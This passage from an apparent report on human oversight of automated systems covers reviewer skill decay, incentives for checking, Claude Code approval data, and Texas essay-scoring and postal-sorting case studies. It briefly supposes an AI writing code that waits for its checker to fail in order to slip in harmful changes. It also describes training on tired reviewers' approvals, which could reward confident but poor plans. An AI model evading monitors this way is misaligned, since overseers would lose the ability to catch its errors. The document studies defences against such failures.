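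The argument holds only if people add information while the checker is working. In Singh and colleagues' model of fallback workers, skill matters only when the AI fails, so a better checker would not by itself make skill less valuable. Some tools also make expert interpretation more useful. Even in Gan and Gan's equations, skill and the checker can reinforce each other if the team allows false alarms on fewer than about 2 percent of sound changes and detects less than half of the errors.

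Reliability can weaken skill in another way if people learn mainly from the AI's failures. *The Institutional Window* (2026) restates a result by Singh and colleagues in which the share of cases people must work on to keep their skill is

γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning from a failure and γ is the speed of forgetting. If learning is ten times as fast as forgetting, people need to work on 50 percent of cases when the AI fails on one in ten, and 91 percent when it fails on one in a hundred. The result technically holds as long as checking a correct answer teaches less than diagnosing a failure. But if a correct answer teaches half as much, the required share rises only from 15 to 17 percent, so the size of this effect depends on something a team would have to measure.

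### How large a reserve the team needs

The minimums discussed earlier for measurement, practice and staffing are amounts of work or numbers of people. Gan and Gan's reserve is instead an amount of skill, which a team can derive from the share of errors it wants to detect without the checker:

required skill = (z(detection target) − z(false-alarm rate))² − baseline.

For a target of 90 percent with 5 percent false alarms, the z values are 1.282 and −1.645. Their difference is about 2.93, its square is 8.56, and subtracting the baseline leaves 8.31. The team with the middle checker has 2.46, so it would need about 3.4 times as much. If the broken checker still supplied some evidence, the team could subtract that from the 8.31 too.

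To measure its skill, the team can plant known errors in some changes and mix them with sound ones. Reviewers then judge all of them without the checker. If they catch half of the errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of the sound changes, d′ is 1.645 and its square is 2.71. Subtracting the score of people without specialised training gives 2.46. With 100 flawed and 100 sound changes, the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8. This is enough to distinguish 2.71 from the 8.56 needed for the 90 percent target, but not to detect one period's loss of 0.37. The test also covers only the types of error the team plants.

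Repeating the test with the checker on can reveal people who rely on it too much. If the two sources are independent, the square of the combined score should equal the square of the reviewers' unaided score plus the square of the checker's own. A shortfall means either that the reviewers and the checker detect the same problems or that the reviewers don't use the checker's evidence well. For example, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which hundreds of radiologists did no better on average with an AI tool, although the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as new evidence even when the predictions were based on the same information they had.

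A team that plans to retrain people once the checker fails needs a larger reserve, because skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which the required skill is 1, people lose 10 percent of their skill per period, and training started at the moment of failure first helps four periods later. A team that starts with exactly 1 has 0.90 one period later, then 0.81 and 0.729. To have enough skill for all four decisions, it must start with

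1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

At the same rate of loss, the 90 percent target would require a starting skill of 11.4 instead of 8.31. A team that started with 8.31 would detect 90 percent of errors at first but only about 81 percent by the fourth decision. A team could start with less skill if new reviewers were about to finish training, outside experts could arrive sooner, or reviewing by hand during the failure kept people in practice.

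### Paying for a minimum or accepting more false alarms

Suppose managers must always keep enough skill to detect at least 50 percent of errors without the checker. In the illustration, this rule adds no cost with the weakest and middle checkers, because those teams already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15 percent. That is still well below the cost of 1.203 with the middle checker, so the team would do better to use the best checker and maintain the required skill than to use a worse checker that keeps people in practice.

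Managers can also set a minimum without knowing how often the checker will fail, which they may be unable to tell from their own records if it has rarely failed. A minimum helps against deliberate attacks too. Someone who wants to slip in a harmful change, or an AI system that writes some of the code, could wait for the checker to fail. In Gan and Gan's illustration, if a failure follows a long normal period, the team with the best checker initially misses 78.5 percent of errors, about nine times its long-run average. The minimum still applies then, but it doesn't cover attacks that use a type of error the team never tested.

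Accepting more false alarms is easier than building skill. If the team with the best checker tolerates false alarms on 20 percent of sound changes during a failure, it detects 50.6 percent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 percent, and the skill required for a 90 percent target falls from 8.31 to 4.26. But reviewers would hold up about 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, which might be tolerable for a week but not for a year.

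Human review alone probably can't meet very strict targets. Without the checker, a reviewer needs a skill of 15.5 to detect 99 percent of errors with a 5 percent false alarm rate, or 9.8 with a 20 percent rate. A team that needs this much protection could keep a second checker or delay releases until the first one works again. Gan and Gan note that the required human reserve may then be small or zero, so their model doesn't support giving people as much work as possible.

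### A study that could test the mechanism

Nobody has yet shown this whole chain of events in a real team. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to many teams, one after another in random order, until all of them have it. Researchers would measure reviewers' skill beforehand, record how much they practise afterwards and regularly test them without the checker. Because more teams have the checker as time passes, the analysis would have to separate its effect from other changes over the same months.

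A second random assignment would give some teams extra training. If that training replaced the lost practice, their unaided detection should decline less. If detection stayed stable in all teams despite less practice, skill may fade too slowly in that job for the model to matter. The study would also need large or repeated tests, because a score from 200 changes is imprecise.

### Why careful checking gets more expensive

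Reviewers who can find errors may still not look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analyse this problem in "The Human-AI Contracting Paradox" (2025). Yin, Su and Li restate and extend that result in "Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox" (2026).

Suppose an AI system writes the team's changes, and a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth $1 and catches 80 percent of errors. The team can't observe her effort, so it pays a bonus for each change that turns out to be right. If 10 percent of the AI's changes contain an error, checking raises her chance of the bonus from 90 to 98 percent, so the bonus has to be at least $12.50 to cover her effort. If only 1 percent contain an error, checking raises her chance from 99 to 99.8 percent, and the bonus has to be at least $125, even though she would have a 99 percent chance of receiving it without checking.

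Yin and colleagues prove that for simple bonuses like this one, the payment needed grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, may slow the growth but can't stop it if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right. The proof leaves out professional pride and the fear of causing an accident, which probably keep many reviewers careful without a bonus.

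According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, a firm facing this cost might delay a better AI system, let the AI work unchecked, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. The summary also suggests that AI with predictable weak spots has an advantage, because people can concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If the team plants an error in 5 percent of changes, a bonus of $25 per planted error caught is enough to make the $1 check worthwhile. The average cost is $1 per change, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so the researchers suggest reusing past AI mistakes. In their tests on survey and protein data, the method cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70 to 80 percent, but the reviewers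 were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the model assumed.

The same planted errors could serve as the skill test that Gan and Gan describe. If the bonus is large enough, a reviewer who still misses the errors probably lacks skill rather than motivation.

### What people do when an AI agent asks for approval

Data from coding agents, which carry out programming tasks over many steps such as editing files and running commands, show how people review AI work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at that time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent.

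Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, and a refusal does not count as an interruption. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people objected less often overall. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied corrections or missing technical context, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who trust agents may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, in which case experience would explain less of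 the difference.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these permission requests with an automated check for new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97 percent of the requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were inattentive.

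More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Only six testers stopped a command that the automated check had allowed. Using both would therefore have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so human review would have added very little in this experiment while the automated check was working well.

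The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they worked in a test environment and had none of their own code to lose. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the experiment, so readers can't calculate d′ for either side. The company also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer without interruption.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A person who gets fewer requests might therefore examine each one more carefully. This effect is the opposite of the skill loss in Gan and Gan's model, but both could occur together, with attention recovering within a day while skill fades over months.

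The automated check still leaves some cases to people. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These decisions are among the hardest in the session, and the person making them may be out of practice at reviewing individual commands.

### Learning to code with an assistant

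Approving commands is a small part of a programmer's skill, and Gan and Gan's reserve depends more on whether people who work with AI still learn enough to understand the code. In "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report a trial with professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), those with AI help scored 17 percent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster.

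Engineers who used the AI to engage with the material tended to keep their learning, unlike those who handed it the work. The researchers identified these patterns afterwards from screen recordings. Because the engineers chose how to use the AI, those who engaged with the material might have been more motivated and learned more anyway.

Other trials disagree about the average effect of assistance but also find that it depends on how people use the assistant. In one with 211 participants, people who had been given access to an assistant scored higher on a later unaided test, and most of the gain remained after a week. Those who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance harmed later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions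 instead of hints.

These results concern people acquiring a skill, so they don't show how quickly experienced reviewers would lose theirs. They matter more for the supply of future reviewers. If junior engineers learn less from ordinary work, training a replacement takes longer, and each additional training period increases the starting reserve in the retraining example.

### When approvals become training data

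Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People have to approve actions that arrive faster than they can understand them, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

In the paper's account of software review, human approvals can also affect how the AI is trained, which doesn't happen in the insurance office example. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge them partly by how often users object. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to read. If developers treat that approval as a success, training will favour confident, readable summaries whether or not the plans are good. The model's approval record then improves because its reviewers have become worse at catching problems. The paper presents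 this as a possible loop and does not test whether it occurs in real products.

To interrupt the erosion of human oversight, the paper recommends that people regularly do their own tasks without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Employers could plant errors and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They could also track review times and rejection rates, but fewer rejections might mean either that the agent has improved or that people have stopped checking. Planted errors can help distinguish between the two. All this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and employers could misuse the results to evaluate staff.

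One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. According to the paper, the two differ because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users partly supports the objection, but it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right moments. Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated this, and training on approvals from worn-out reviewers could make AI less aligned.

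### Less oversight or better-aimed oversight?

People who stop approving individual commands may still direct the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that users examine them.

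Expertise in the subject seems to help. One instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts verifiably succeeded 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. But an AI model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Some people may therefore have been rated as experts because their session was going well.

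Research from outside the company also supports concentrating people on uncertain cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

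This kind of policy is good for accuracy today, but it leaves people with little practice on ordinary cases and no evidence about the AI's confident mistakes. Deliberately giving people some tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes, would address the first problem. Having people check a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident would address the second. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also recommends matching oversight to the task. An edit that is easy to undo needs less supervision than deleting a database, and an organisation should find out how many agents one person can supervise without getting too tired or making too many errors.

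The available evidence favours the automated check for approving single commands. The testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so removing most approval requests would have reduced direct protection only slightly while the check was working. It is still unclear whether experienced users oversee the rest of the work better, because Anthropic's figures count approvals and interruptions, not the errors people catch.

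To test whether giving up step-by-step approvals weakens oversight, a company could plant harmless errors in plans and finished code, then randomly assign experienced users either to approve each step or to let the agent run. If both groups caught the same number of errors, giving up the approvals would have done little to weaken oversight. Some sessions should also run without the automated check, to measure how many errors users catch on their own.

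## Texas exam scoring and United States mail: a fixed human share and none

A company can test its reviewers with planted errors because it knows where the errors are. A school essay has no score known in advance, because the right score is the one trained readers would give, and they often disagree. Even so, Texas scores millions of written exam answers by machine, and it sends at least a quarter of them to people. The United States Postal Service also divides work between software and people, but it sets no minimum human share, and its workers see only the addresses that the software can't read.

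Neither service bases people's workload on their measured accuracy. Texas fixed the minimum share of answers that people score in advance, and the Postal Service sends people whatever the software can't read. If the scorers in Texas made more mistakes one week, they would still get just as many answers the next. Neither case therefore contains the whole loop, but both show what happens to the evidence about a model when people do much less of the work.

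### How Texas scores an answer

Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, or STAAR, every year from third grade. In 2023, the state redesigned the exam to include six to seven times as many written-answer questions. That December, it began scoring these answers with software that it calls an automated scoring engine. According to The Texas Tribune, the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) gives much larger numbers, a cut of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, but both accounts describe a reduction of roughly two thirds.

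The engine learns each question separately. Students first answer a new question in a field test, and teachers pick out answers that clearly deserve each possible score. Human scorers study these examples and must pass a test before they score any answers. The engine then trains on about 3,000 human-scored answers, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a guide from a regional service centre for Texas schools. The engine's developers keep some of the scored answers out of training to check how often its scores match those people gave.

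During the exam, the engine scores every answer written in English. A separate statistical model then gives each score a confidence value, which estimates how likely the score is to match the one a person would give. The state sends the answers with the lowest values to people. Many of these answers lie on the border between two scores. The engine also attaches a condition code to unusual answers, such as those that are blank, mostly copied from the reading passage, or full of words that did not appear in the training answers. Answers with some of these codes also go to a person.

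The scorers don't see the engine's score, and theirs is the one that counts. Two people read every essay that the state sends for human scoring, and a second person reads a quarter of the shorter answers. Officials compare the engine's scores with the human ones every day. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the scores don't match closely enough, it pauses the scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers.

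As a routine step in spring 2024, Texas reprogrammed the scoring engine for every reading question, using scores that people had just given to that year's answers. It then ran the new version on all the answers again. The engine does not learn from one answer to the next, but people's scores still change it through this reprogramming.

### What fills the 25 percent

Answers the engine flags as low-confidence or unusual count towards the 25 percent, according to ESC Region 13. Suppose students write 1,000 answers, so people have to score at least 250. If the engine flags 200 answers, people have to score only 50 of the other 800. If it flags 250, the state can meet its minimum without anyone reading an unflagged answer. It would then have no human scores to compare with the ones the engine gave on its own.

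Texas has done better than its rule requires, because it also draws a random sample. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading exams, covers 9.7 million answers. The totals below are the sums of its figures for short answers and essays.

| Why a person scored the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 10% |
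| Condition code | 222,471 | 2% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28% |

About a third of the answers that people scored came from the random sample. The sample contained roughly 30,000 to 47,000 answers per question, whereas the insurance office needed a few hundred claims. A sample a tenth as large would still be enough to estimate, to within about 1.5 percentage points, how often the engine and people agree on a short-answer question.

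The low-confidence group was so large because each version of the engine flags about a tenth of the answers, and the state used flags from both the original and the reprogrammed version. The report discusses using only the final version's flags, but people would then score roughly 22 percent of answers, below the 25 percent minimum. It suggests making up the difference by either flagging more answers as low-confidence or enlarging the random sample. Only a larger random sample would add evidence about ordinary answers.

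The minimum human share has not changed. The Texas Education Agency set it at 25 percent in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), and Menchaca (2026) still reported it as a quarter in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. But the random sample could shrink to nothing without changing that figure, so a parent who wanted to know how well the state checks the engine would have to ask about the sample.

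The results for short answers show how much the choice of answers matters.

| Short answers | Two people give the same score | Engine matches the final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

If Texas had checked only the low-confidence answers, the engine would have appeared about 15 points worse than it did on the random sample, and people would have appeared 6 points less consistent. This is the case-mix problem from the insurance office, and here it affects the figures for both the engine and people.

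The engine's 87.1 percent doesn't prove that it scores better than people. When two readers disagree on a short answer, an expert decides, so the final score is more reliable than a single reader's. An engine that agrees with the final score more often than two readers agree with each other could still be no better than a careful reader.

### Zeros that no person reads

The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter to testing coordinators, lists condition codes for answers that are very short, repetitive or mostly copied, and says that trained scorers review answers given these codes. According to the technical report on the spring 2024 exams, however, only three of the nine codes sent an answer to a person, and the other six gave it an automatic zero.

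About 10 percent of essays, or roughly 320,000, received an automatic zero that spring. Nearly half of them had eight words or fewer, and most of the others were largely copied from the exam. Few of these essays can have deserved any points, but the random sample seems to have left them out. It contained 9 percent of all essays, a tenth of the 90 percent that did not get an automatic zero. In third grade, almost 16 percent of essays got an automatic zero and the sample contained 8.5 percent of the total, again about a tenth of the rest.

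If the software wrongly gave a zero to an essay with many long quotations, the daily checks would miss the error. Someone at the student's school would have to notice it and ask for a new score.

The report also considers ending human review of answers with too many unfamiliar words. People read about 65,000 of these in spring 2024 and, on almost every question, gave at least 97 percent of them a zero, so ending the review seems reasonable. But the state would then have no way to notice if such answers began to deserve higher scores, perhaps because students were using slang that wasn't in the training answers. Having people score a random few hundred a year would cost little and let the state keep checking.

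### Why scores rise after a second reading

School districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore an answer. A rescore costs $50 unless the score goes up, and the score can't go down. In 2025, the Dallas school district sent in 5,420 tests, and 35 percent came back with higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The year before, about 43 percent of more than 4,600 rescored answers gained points. At one Dallas high school, rescoring changed seven students' English exam results from failing to passing.

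Other districts followed. Menchaca reports that requests across the state rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in 2026, and that more than 13,300 reading scores went up in 2026, or about 21 percent of the requests.

These figures don't give the engine's error rate, because the tests districts send are not a fair sample. Districts pick the tests they think deserve more points, and they have to pay when they are wrong. Successful requests made up only about 0.2 percent of the reading tests students took in 2025.

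Some scores would rise even if the engine and the first readers had made no unusual mistakes. In the random sample from 2024, two readers gave the same essay different scores for its ideas 31 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the grade. If the second reader is as likely to be generous as strict, a second reading would raise that score in roughly 16 to 20 percent of essays. It would lower the score just as often, but the state ignores reductions. The actual rescoring procedure differs from this simple comparison, but the calculation shows how ordinary disagreement alone could raise a fifth of scores.

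In 2026, people had given 42 percent of the scores that went up, and the engine had given the other 58 percent. Since people score only a little over a quarter of all answers, their scores seem to rise more often than the engine's. But the state sends people the borderline answers, where a second reader is most likely to disagree, so this doesn't mean they are worse scorers. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of the 64,489 requests concerned scores from each.

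The best evidence on whether the engine is too strict comes from the random sample. In spring 2024, the engine's average essay scores in every grade were within 0.15 points of the human averages, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, on scales of 4 points for language and 6 for ideas. But on 7 to 13 percent of essays, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human score by 2 points or more. An engine can therefore be fair to a large district on average and still fail a student who should have passed.

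One result from 2025 is harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas sent in about 450 third-grade tests, and 85 percent of them gained points. Nearly 40 percent rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that districts sent in. Something probably went wrong with that year's scoring. The fault could have been in the engine, the instructions to human scorers, or both. The random sample for that essay should show whether the problem affected all third-graders or only the tests that districts chose.

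Several districts sued the state, partly over the automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. The judge, Scott Brister, pointed out that rescoring can show whether a person agreed with the machine, but not necessarily which was right.

Since December 2025, the state has also rescored essays without a request when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to a Texas Education Agency bulletin (2026). This should reduce the number of students who fail because of one strict reading. But these essays are no more representative than the ones districts choose, so the results can't replace a random sample.

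### The 27,200 students with extra credit

In September 2026, during the dispute over automated scoring, Texas announced that about 27,200 students would receive extra credit on their reading exams after a manual review. The automated engine had not scored any of these answers, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), so the extra credit does not show that the engine failed.

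The state reviews its results every year, without any district having to ask. Subject specialists looked at questions that students answer by typing a number, a word or a short phrase, and found acceptable answers that did not fit the original scoring rules. An agency spokesperson gave the example of a student typing "ferst" for "first". About 1.7 percent of the 1.6 million exams reviewed gained points, and the ratings of nine schools and five districts went up.

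The mistake was therefore in the rules, which people had written too narrowly, and is little evidence of how well either the engine or human readers judge essays. It does show the value of having people recheck answers that nobody has flagged, since applying a fixed rule correctly doesn't reveal that the rule is wrong.

### When human judgement is the only yardstick

The insurance office can check its model on any claim whose right answer becomes known, even if no reviewer saw the claim, but Texas can check its engine only on answers that a person has also scored. If people scored fewer ordinary answers, the state would know less about how well both the human scorers and the engine perform.

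If Texas dropped the random sample and sent people only the flagged answers, it would still have more than 1.8 million human scores a year, but none for the roughly 80 percent of answers the engine had not flagged. If the engine began to score a new style of writing wrongly while its confidence stayed high, no human scorer would see those answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational policy, described a related worry to The Austin Chronicle, that over time "People stop checking."

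The engine could need checking because students may adapt their writing to it. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told the same newspaper that she thought she had once used AI to score her students' practice essays, because a machine would be judging the real ones. A school district in Brownsville has added automated scoring to its exam preparation. If students learned to write what the engine rewards without writing better, their essays might get high scores with high confidence. Readers who don't know the engine's score could catch this, but only if they are sent essays that the engine scored confidently.

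Human scorers can drift too. If this year's scorers were stricter than last year's, the state would reprogram the engine to match them, and the two sets of scores would still agree. To detect the change, the state could mix essays from earlier years into the scorers' work and compare the new scores with the old ones. This is similar to planting errors in software, except that the known answer is an earlier human judgement.

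The answers that Texas uses to reprogram its scoring engine are less representative than they seem. In spring 2024, human scores arrived in time for 29 percent of the short answers and 17 percent of the essays in the random sample. Two readers had agreed on most of these answers, probably because disagreements take longer to settle, so the engine learned mainly from the clearer cases. The report notes that these early scores made the readers seem too consistent, and it uses the full sample to measure agreement.

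### Training a model on answers it helped to produce

Texas avoids another problem by hiding the engine's score from its human readers. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) studies what can happen when people see a model's suggestion before giving their own answer, and developers then train the next version of the model on those answers.

The researchers used the knapsack problem, a puzzle in which people choose items to pack in a bag with a weight limit. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to maximize the total value. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers knew exactly how good every answer was. They gave 1,408 participants suggestions from models of varying quality. Participants improved on the suggestions from many of these models, but they would have improved more if they had made better use of the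 good suggestions. Paying them more for better answers did not help.

Suppose the first model packs bags worth 80 percent of the maximum, and people who see its suggestions reach 86 percent. A second model learns from their answers and also reaches about 86 percent, which people raise to 89. The improvement shrinks each round until people add nothing. From their data, Sühr and colleagues estimate that the process would settle at around 92 percent of the maximum.

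That is a good result, since each round improves on the last. But the process stops short of the best solution, and in other settings it could stop much lower. An organisation that judged the model by people's answers would have no sign of the shortfall, because the model would match those answers. In the knapsack experiment, the researchers could see the remaining 8 percent only because they had a separate way to calculate the right solution, which nobody has for an essay.

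A random sample protects Texas only as long as the people who score it form their own opinion before seeing the engine's score. If Texas showed readers that score first, perhaps to help them work faster, they would probably agree with it more often, and the scoring might seem to have improved. But the human scores would no longer be an independent check, and the next version of the engine would learn partly from its own earlier scores. The engine's advice might help some readers, but the state would find it much harder to tell whether it did.

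### Mail that machines can't read

Unlike an essay, an address on an envelope has a right answer that doesn't depend on the reader. The Postal Service's sorting machines photograph each letter, and software tries to read the address. If the software fails, the machine sends the image to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer types enough of the address for a computer to identify it. The letter can then continue by machine.

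The Postal Service once had 55 of these centres. It closed all but one as software went from reading under half of the addresses to reading about 99 percent. People used to receive more than 500 images for every 1,000 addresses and now receive about 10. There was no minimum human share to slow the decline, and the remaining centre has taken on the harder work.

The 99 percent is the software's coverage, not its accuracy, so it includes addresses that the software read wrongly without detecting a problem. A computer can easily catch some of these mistakes by rejecting addresses that don't exist. But if the software reads 17 Oak Street as 11 Oak Street and both houses exist, the letter may go to the wrong one.

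Mail delivery provides a check on the software that Texas exam scoring lacks. A letter carrier can see the original envelope and may notice that it doesn't belong on the route. If not, the recipient may hand it back. Either can reveal a software mistake on a letter that no keyer saw, so the Postal Service can keep learning about the software's errors even though people read very few addresses. If misdelivered mail did not increase as the centres closed, the shift to machines was probably warranted.

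The check is far from complete. The person at number 11 may throw the letter away, and the sender may never find out. A count of misdelivered letters also combines mistakes by the software, the keyers and the carriers. To measure the keyers' accuracy, the Postal Service would have to trace misdelivered letters back to the stored images, or mix images with known addresses into the keyers' ordinary work.

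Even then, comparing the keyers' error rate with the software's rate on legible addresses would repeat the insurance office's mistake with hard claims, because keyers now get mostly writing that the software can't decipher. But the comparison wouldn't take any work away from the keyers, because they receive images for which the software has no usable answer, regardless of their past mistakes.

Closing centres may not have left the remaining keyers short of practice, because concentrating the work in one place can give fewer people a full day of difficult images. They get less practice on ordinary handwriting, but that skill is probably easier to recover.

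The weak point is the number of people in reserve. If the share of addresses that the software can read fell from 99 to 98 percent, people would have to read twice as many images. If it fell to 90 percent, they would have to read ten times as many, which one centre could not handle for long, however skilled its staff. Texas would face a similar shortage if it had to give up its scoring engine. According to an agency spokesperson quoted by Menchaca, scoring all the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. But scorers were already temporary workers before the engine was introduced, and new ones learn the work from examples and a qualifying test, so Texas might be able to rebuild its workforce for the next exam, though not in the middle of one.
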